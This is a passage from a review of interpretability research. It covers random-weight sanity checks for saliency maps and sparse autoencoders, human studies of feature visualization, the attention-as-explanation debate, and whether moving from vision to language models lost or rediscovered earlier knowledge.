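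Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs in the maps soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the input or something close to it. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit stays visible.

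The group also trained small networks on pictures of digits with shuffled labels. They memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical program that involves no training at all. They showed why the two can look alike with a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

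∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ a(i + k, j + l) w(k, l)

where k and l run from −1 to 1, w holds the nine weights, and a is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In a patch of clear sky, a is the same at all nine positions, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, a is often 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the sum changes. The outline can therefore appear even if the weights are random.

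*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this verdict. It describes tasks in which each picture contains two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and only one determines the label. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The result of the test therefore depends on the pictures. In a photograph of a single bird, an edge detector and a correct explanation would both highlight the bird. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but a map's appearance is still a poor guide to its correctness, and researchers still run the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses low similarity between maps before and after randomization as evidence for a new kind of vision transformer.

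### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

More than six years after the saliency study, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on the same models with random weights. As another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so nothing in the input identified the token.

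A language model then wrote explanations for 100 entries from each dictionary and used them to judge whether marked words in a passage fitted the explanation. For the largest model, scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with new random vectors scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

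The likely reason is that a random transformer still starts from the same vector whenever a token occurs. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

so the same few features are active, only in new directions, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random nonlinear layers make activations sparser. They left open which effect matters more.

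One entry from a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the company name "Stark Raving Solutions". The automatic explanation missed this simple pattern and instead described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

To detect such entries, the group used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activation spreads over different tokens. An entry active only on "Stark" has zero entropy. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Only trained models had entries that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations, a difference between the dictionaries that the usual scores had not shown.

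The paper first circulated as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The group later changed the title to fault the metrics, which fits the evidence better. They explicitly don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models, and they tested only one family of models and one dataset.

### Randomizing the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The group fixed either the encoder, which determines when each entry is active, or the decoder, which holds the entries' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

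| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one entry | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 79% | 66% | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 64% | 0.64 |

Automatic interpretability scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version whose decoder was close to random directions. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

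That near-tie is less damaging than it sounds, because the passages that activate an entry depend on the encoder, which is fully trained in this version. The decoder can also learn a good deal. If r is the random starting direction and f is a true feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixing the encoder is a harder test of interpretability, and only about 30% of entries scored above 0.7 in that test. Across models and layers, full training was also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in about two-thirds of the comparisons for the other two measures in the table.

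Tests on artificial data give stronger evidence because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, top-K, recovered 43%. The group expects recovery to be harder with real features, which tend to occur together, unlike the artificial ones.

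They also tried a version of the control on images, comparing Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders for CLIP with random ones. Some trained entries in two layers showed clearer concepts, while many in two others were ambiguous. But they judged this by looking at pictures, the practice Adebayo and colleagues had found misleading.

As of 2026, a high interpretability score for a dictionary means little without a baseline. The baseline can be random, or it can be parts of the transformer itself, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

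### Photographs against optimized images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much optimized images help people understand InceptionV1. Participants studied strongly and weakly activating examples, then chose between two new photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later ran a version of this task on nine models. In the 2020 study, the examples were either optimized images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or ordinary photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline.

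| Examples shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, 10 participants | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, 23 other participants | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, same 23 participants | 73% | 64% |

With no examples, people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Channels that looked especially interpretable had no clear advantage over random ones, which eases the worry that published pictures come from unusually good channels.

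The test may favour photographs, because the new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but a test on natural images provides little evidence about whether optimized images are better for finding unusual inputs that activate a channel.

Ruling out the wrong image, a shortcut later found to inflate scores on this task, could have helped participants here too. Three of them said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. But photographs also worked better when people saw only strongly activating examples, so the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage.

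Colin and colleagues summarise a 2021 follow-up in which Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Optimized images helped, but not much more than photographs did. Colin and colleagues combined the two in their 2026 study of vision transformers.

### One direction and several datasets

Photographs did well in this experiment partly because the examples and the test images both came from ImageNet. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) chose a direction in BERT's activations and read the sentences that activated it most in different datasets. The sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear meaning, but those from another suggested a different one.

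Suppose a direction responds to both football results and recipes. Its top sentences might all be about football in a collection of newspaper articles and all about cooking in a collection of household advice. A reader of either collection would see a consistent pattern but miss part of what the direction responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to common datasets, which cover only small slices of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They distinguish directions that track a concept everywhere from those that do so only in one region of the activation space or within one dataset.

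They advised using several datasets. That advice applies equally to photographs, and a small change to Borowski and colleagues' experiment could test it. People would learn from ImageNet examples and then make predictions about, say, medical scans or drawings. If their accuracy fell sharply, ImageNet examples would be a poor guide to what the channel does elsewhere, even if people had done well on the original task.

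### Changing the explanation but not the output

Optimized images can be manipulated, which is a more basic weakness. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualization produced pictures they chose, unrelated to what the units normally detect, while the networks still behaved normally on natural images. This is possible because images being optimized look unlike photographs, so an added circuit can recognise them and respond differently.

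The researchers also found that even networks that hadn't been tampered with process optimized images very differently from natural ones. They proved that feature visualization can't be reliable for neural networks in general without further assumptions. The proof doesn't imply that a particular picture is wrong, and the evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors didn't come from optimized images alone.

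Language researchers had argued over a similar problem four years earlier. Many text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks at the time, used attention to combine information from different words, and people often read the attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that these weights often disagreed with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

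Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that picking new weights for one input at a time doesn't show that a trained model would ever use them. They proposed several tests, including one that compares learned weights with uniform ones to see whether a task needs attention at all. In another, they gave a simpler model fixed attention weights. Weights from ordinary training helped it more than the adversarial ones did, so the learned weights did contain information about the task. They also argued that whether attention is an explanation depends on what people mean by the word.

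Neither side could fully prove its case for transformers, because a head can attend strongly to a word and still copy nothing useful from it. By 2025, researchers such as Kamath and colleagues were treating the attention pattern itself as something to be explained.

### Whether language researchers had to find the controls again

Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as the source of their random-weights control. Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random one-layer transformers in 2023, and the interpretability scores differed between the two. This gap narrows as models get larger, so scores that distinguish trained from random weights in a small model may not do so in a large one. That may help explain why the problem in larger models came to light only in 2025.

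Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues but not the saliency paper, although their title echoes that paper's title. So some researchers in the field now seem to know the control through later work rather than from the saliency paper itself.

Some of the same people worked on both kinds of model. Adebayo and colleagues thank Martin Wattenberg for feedback on the saliency paper, and he later co-wrote the BERT paper. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, cites both papers and warns that patching along a chosen direction can give a misleading picture of how a language model works. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition.

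The other pairs don't fit a pattern of text researchers following image researchers. The BERT paper came out only six months after Borowski and colleagues' study and varied the dataset instead of the type of example. The attention dispute came before the work on manipulated visualizations. Citations can't prove how anyone first had an idea, but the evidence that language researchers adopted the random-weights test late is stronger than the evidence that they had to reinvent it.

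### Controls that only one field uses

Both fields now use random weights, random directions and tasks with a planted answer to test explanations. Examples of planted answers include the captions in the TCAV experiments and the passwords that Graham and colleagues trained into language models.

Large experiments with human participants are still mostly done in image research. Colin and colleagues collected 16,835 responses to compare neurons with dictionary directions, while a single author did the rating when Bricken and colleagues made that comparison in a language model. Language researchers more often use another language model as the rater, which is how the entries from random transformers got their good scores. Since lay participants did as well as experts with InceptionV1, crowd workers might be able to judge text features too, though reading twenty passages takes longer than looking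 at nine pictures.

Shuffling the training labels is also harder to do with text. A next-token predictor has no separate labels because its targets come from the text itself, so shuffling the words would destroy the input as well. Image researchers could easily adopt Chen's shuffled explanations, a control from language-model research. In Colin and colleagues' description task, for example, new participants could try to locate a feature using either its own description or one written for a different feature.

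## Whether the move from images to language lost or gained knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability should have moved so completely to language models. Some think it should have, because language models have the greatest capabilities and pose the greatest risks. Others think that images would teach the field more, or that researchers who made the move ignored earlier findings. Much of this dispute took place in the comments on Sonia Joseph's March 2024 blog post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, which introduced Prisma, the toolkit for studying vision transformers. In the post, Joseph (2024) argued that future general AI will handle images and other inputs as well as text, and called it crucial for safety to build up research on them now.

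In a comment under Joseph's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to the word "crucial". He thought studying several kinds of model was a reasonable way for the field to diversify, but that mechanistic interpretability hadn't yet done anything useful for any kind of model, and that the main obstacle was showing that it could. He compared Joseph's argument to saying that fusion researchers can't only study building plants in the US, because other countries will need them too. Other countries will need plants, but nobody has a working one yet. This is an argument for showing that a method works on one kind of model before extending it to others, and it would apply equally if the first success came from image models.

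The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, replied that some lessons might apply to every kind of model but be easier to learn from images.

### What image models could teach

One reason nostalgebraist gave is that an image generator such as Stable Diffusion has far fewer weights than a language model that does comparably impressive things, so there is less to interpret. This advantage depends on which models one compares. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts* describes an image editor built on SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion with 3.5 billion weights. That is more than Gemma 2 2B and a little under half of Llama 3.1 8B, two language models that researchers often study. Neither is nearly as capable as the best language models, but it's hard to say which language model is as impressive as a given image generator.

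Another reason is that researchers sometimes know exactly what an image model should output. An image autoencoder, for example, should reproduce its input image. Other small networks learn a single three-dimensional scene and output what is at any given point. If researchers build the scene in 3D software, they can check every output against it.

Researchers can calculate how much a unit in an image autoencoder reduces the error in a pixel, because they know the pixel's correct value. Suppose the brightness should be 0.80 and the autoencoder outputs 0.78. If ablating one unit changes the output to 0.70, the unit had reduced the error from 0.10 to 0.02. In a language model, if ablating a unit lowers the probability of "quiet" after "The village was" from 6% to 4%, the unit had made "quiet" more likely. That seems sensible, but nobody knows whether the best probability is 4%, 6% or 10%. Researchers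 can still measure whether the unit improves predictions on average over a lot of text.

As nostalgebraist acknowledged, this isn't strictly a difference between images and text, since people also train text autoencoders. Some text tasks also have a known answer, such as closing a Python string with the right quotation mark, but Gao and colleagues trained special models to get a readable circuit for that task. With image autoencoders, researchers get known answers from models that people already use.

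### Features without names

Language models may also seem easier to understand than they are. Researchers have looked for the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Grammar already has a name for her role, the indirect object. Nobody looks for the circuit that identifies a "frobnoloid", nostalgebraist's invented word for a category that is useful to a model but has no human name. When researchers can't describe part of a model in familiar terms, they may conclude that their method has failed or that the model is doing something bizarre. But nostalgebraist expects much of what language models do to involve these unnamed categories.

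Images come with fewer ready-made concepts than text, although image classifiers use labels that people chose. Studying image generators might therefore teach researchers how to deal with features they can't name, which would help them study language models.

Joseph went further and suggested that language could be the special case. In her view, language is a layer on top of perception that culture has already divided into convenient pieces, so people are likely to understand a language model's features from the start. She compared interpretability for language to algebra and interpretability for other inputs to abstract algebra. An AI system might also use sensors with no human equivalent, as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields. She described these ideas as intuitions she had not yet formalized.

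Image models contain features that nobody would have thought to look for. The Circuits researchers had to coin the name "high-low frequency detector", and Kim and colleagues found a feature in a vision transformer for the narrow space between two objects. Language models also have unfamiliar features, such as one that Ameisen and colleagues found for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found it without choosing the concept in advance, so the problem nostalgebraist describes is less serious for methods that learn features from activations. The problem can return when researchers score those features by how well a short description predicts them, because a feature that is hard to describe gets a low score even if it is important to how the model works.

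Joseph expected DINO, which learns from images alone, to be freer of human biases than CLIP but perhaps harder to interpret, because captions push CLIP towards human concepts. In Colin and colleagues' later pointing task, CLIP scored almost the same as DINOv3, and SigLIP almost the same as DINOv2, so training with captions made little difference within either pair. But the researchers tested the features that mattered most for ImageNet labels, and that choice would tend to leave out features without names.

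Captions also make possible a method that language researchers rarely use. Joseph's later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, describes TEXTSPAN, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt developed for CLIP. CLIP represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so a phrase can label a direction inside the image model. TEXTSPAN records an attention head's outputs on many pictures and picks the phrase that explains the most variance in them. It then picks the phrase that explains the most of what is left, and repeats. Joseph would like to see researchers try this on CLIP's text encoder and in language models more generally.

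However, TEXTSPAN can only choose from a prepared list of phrases. Adding more phrases doesn't fully solve this, because several phrases together can explain a head's variance even if none of them describes what the head does.

Automatic descriptions can also miss features that do have ordinary names, because the model may describe the obvious subject of the picture instead. Joseph and her collaborators showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs in which a neuron was active on the leaves, but GPT-4 kept describing the frogs. When they masked the frogs, it often had too little context to recognise what remained.

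### Work that researchers repeated

MIT researcher Stephen Casper argued in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts that began in 2023, that interpretability should be judged by whether it helps engineers find and fix problems. He thought that mechanistic work in AI safety relied too much on toy problems and selected examples. He also argued that its researchers had renamed or rederived ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, their work on polysemantic neurons and superposition overlapped with earlier research on disentanglement.

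Disentanglement research tries to train a network so that each unit represents one factor behind the data. Much of it used simple pictures, such as shapes that vary in size, rotation and position. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can do this from unlabelled data without making assumptions about the model or the data. The simplest case shows why. Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero. Now define

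u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as the original factors. A network could use u and v to describe every picture just as well, so nothing in the data shows which pair is real.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this by assuming that features are usually absent. If z₁ and z₂ are each zero 99% of the time, then on an input where only z₁ is present, both u and v are nonzero. Describing the data with u and v therefore takes about twice as many active entries, so the penalty on activity favours z₁ and z₂. The simplest disentanglement methods lacked this assumption, but sparse autoencoders depend on it being true of real features. Researchers who knew the earlier result would have had good reason to test it from the start.

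Using sparsity isn't new either. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse on a Stanford researcher's page, mocks the field for ignoring older methods. It mentions K-SVD, which also learns a dictionary of directions, and SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder to make word vectors interpretable several years before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

SPINE was a method for text, which complicates the claim that knowledge was lost in the move from images. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how a "mechanistic" community formed alongside researchers who already studied the internals of language models. They distinguish four uses of the word. Narrowly, it means research that makes causal claims, and more broadly any research on a model's internals. People also use it for the newer community, or for all of interpretability, whatever the method. On this account,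 the newcomers left image research and also entered a field with its own history, including the dispute over attention in which Wiegreffe had taken part.

The evidence that language researchers repeated earlier work is mixed. They were late to adopt the random-weights control, and activation addition seems to have developed independently of TCAV, but some people had worked on both image and language models. In *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities*, Joseph wonders to what extent work on circuits and sparse autoencoders is rederiving older research on causality and disentanglement. But she notes that the older research seldom aimed to control or audit a model, so the newer work may reach quite different conclusions.

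### Language-model tools in vision research

Researchers have since applied tools developed for language models to image models. Joseph based Prisma on TransformerLens, a library for studying language models. In an early demonstration, she patched a vision transformer's activations at the class token in a single attention head, which changed the model's label from tabby cat to Border collie. She left open whether that head does the same for other pictures with cats and dogs.

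*Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a 2025 workshop at the major computer-vision conference CVPR, has 11 papers. One uses sparse autoencoders, a method from language research, to study how branches specialise in InceptionV1, the network where much of this work began. Another uses them to study hierarchies in vision models, and a third examines the residual stream of ResNet18. Joseph co-wrote a paper on a new kind of lens for vision transformers. The workshop also draws on methods from image research, with another paper using activation maximization, the idea behind feature visualization, to study responses in the brain's cortex.

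Image generators are a newer subject for interpretability research. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on image generators and used the features to edit pictures. They presented this as a test of whether a method that had worked on language models would transfer, and said that mechanistic work on image generators lagged behind work on language models. A diffusion model runs many times to make one picture, so researchers have to choose which denoising step to study as well as which layer. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, compared features across layers and denoising steps.

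In 2026 Żukowska and colleagues used patching to find circuits in vision transformers, and Zhou and colleagues studied transcoder features in a convolutional network. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) covers image generators and models that combine images and text, and bases its list of open problems on how these models differ from language models.

Some of these tools started with images. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a sparse dictionary on small patches of photographs, and its entries came to resemble edge detectors. In 2016, before anyone had built a transformer, Veit and colleagues analysed the paths through a ResNet's running sum. Language research therefore contributed less through basic ideas than through the work of applying them to large models and the shared software that made them easy to reuse.

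The tools also need changes before they work on images. Prisma's ordinary autoencoders had hundreds of active entries per image patch, far more than is typical for language models. Patching needs a suitable second input. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman attributes the shortage of research on models that combine images and text to the lack of good ways to alter an image, and presents a new method, NOTICE, for doing so. Even the definition of an induction head doesn't carry over directly, because an image has no "next" patch when attention runs in every direction.

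Joseph also became sceptical of superposition as an explanation. In CLIP, for example, researchers had found a politics neuron whose meaning depended on how active it was. Researchers who look only at a neuron's strongest activations may mistake this dependence for superposition. They may then conclude that a sparse autoencoder has removed superposition when it has actually separated different levels of activation.

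Expectations about what a network will learn are harder to carry over from image models to language models than tools are. Chris Olah suggested that as image models improve, they might go from being easy to understand to having confused concepts, then clearer ones, and eventually concepts alien to people. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* asks whether this also applies to language models. There isn't much support for it even in image models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine and found that larger models were no easier to interpret, though all nine may have been at the same stage.

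### Whether usefulness has to come first

In his fusion comparison, Greenblatt assumes that the main difficulty is making interpretability useful at all, and that different kinds of input add little to it. The history of the methods only partly supports this. Sparse autoencoders and patching transferred to images with some changes, but feature visualization worked on image models for years before anyone could make it work well on transformer language models. Adapting a method to a new kind of input may therefore take substantial new research.

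Another commenter under Joseph's post rejected his standard. They said interpretability is meant to explain how models work, and that it had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Greenblatt was sceptical that it had. A third person agreed that induction heads seemed to be a big part of the explanation but was still confused about both induction heads and in-context learning. So even if researchers aim only to understand models, they need a way to tell when they have succeeded.

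Greenblatt's test was whether a method does something specific better than existing methods, at least in an artificial setting. He thought mechanistic interpretability almost never passed, but that it was fine for a young field not to have passed yet. Casper applied a similar standard in May 2024, when Anthropic published work on sparse autoencoders in one of its commercial models. He wrote that the work fell short of his predictions, which included practical uses that the paper didn't demonstrate.

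Later results in language are mixed. In *AxBench*, asking a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's persona vectors, by contrast, limited unwanted traits during fine-tuning with little or no loss on a knowledge test. In vision, Kim and colleagues reduced a model's reliance on misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars, by ablating features they had found in its circuits. But to pass Greenblatt's test, this method would have to work better than other ways of removing the cue, such as training on photographs of freight cars without graffiti.

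Joseph's view had hardened by her later post, written after she joined Meta's AI lab as a visiting researcher. She was "pretty bearish" on prioritizing language models over other kinds, and noted that the lab shared this view. Some faults also occur only where a model processes images. Rudman found that the image encoders in models that combine images and text represent geometrically different shapes in nearly the same way, and he reports near-zero accuracy on counting the sides of abstract shapes. Researchers who studied only how these models handle text would have had no reason to suspect the encoder.
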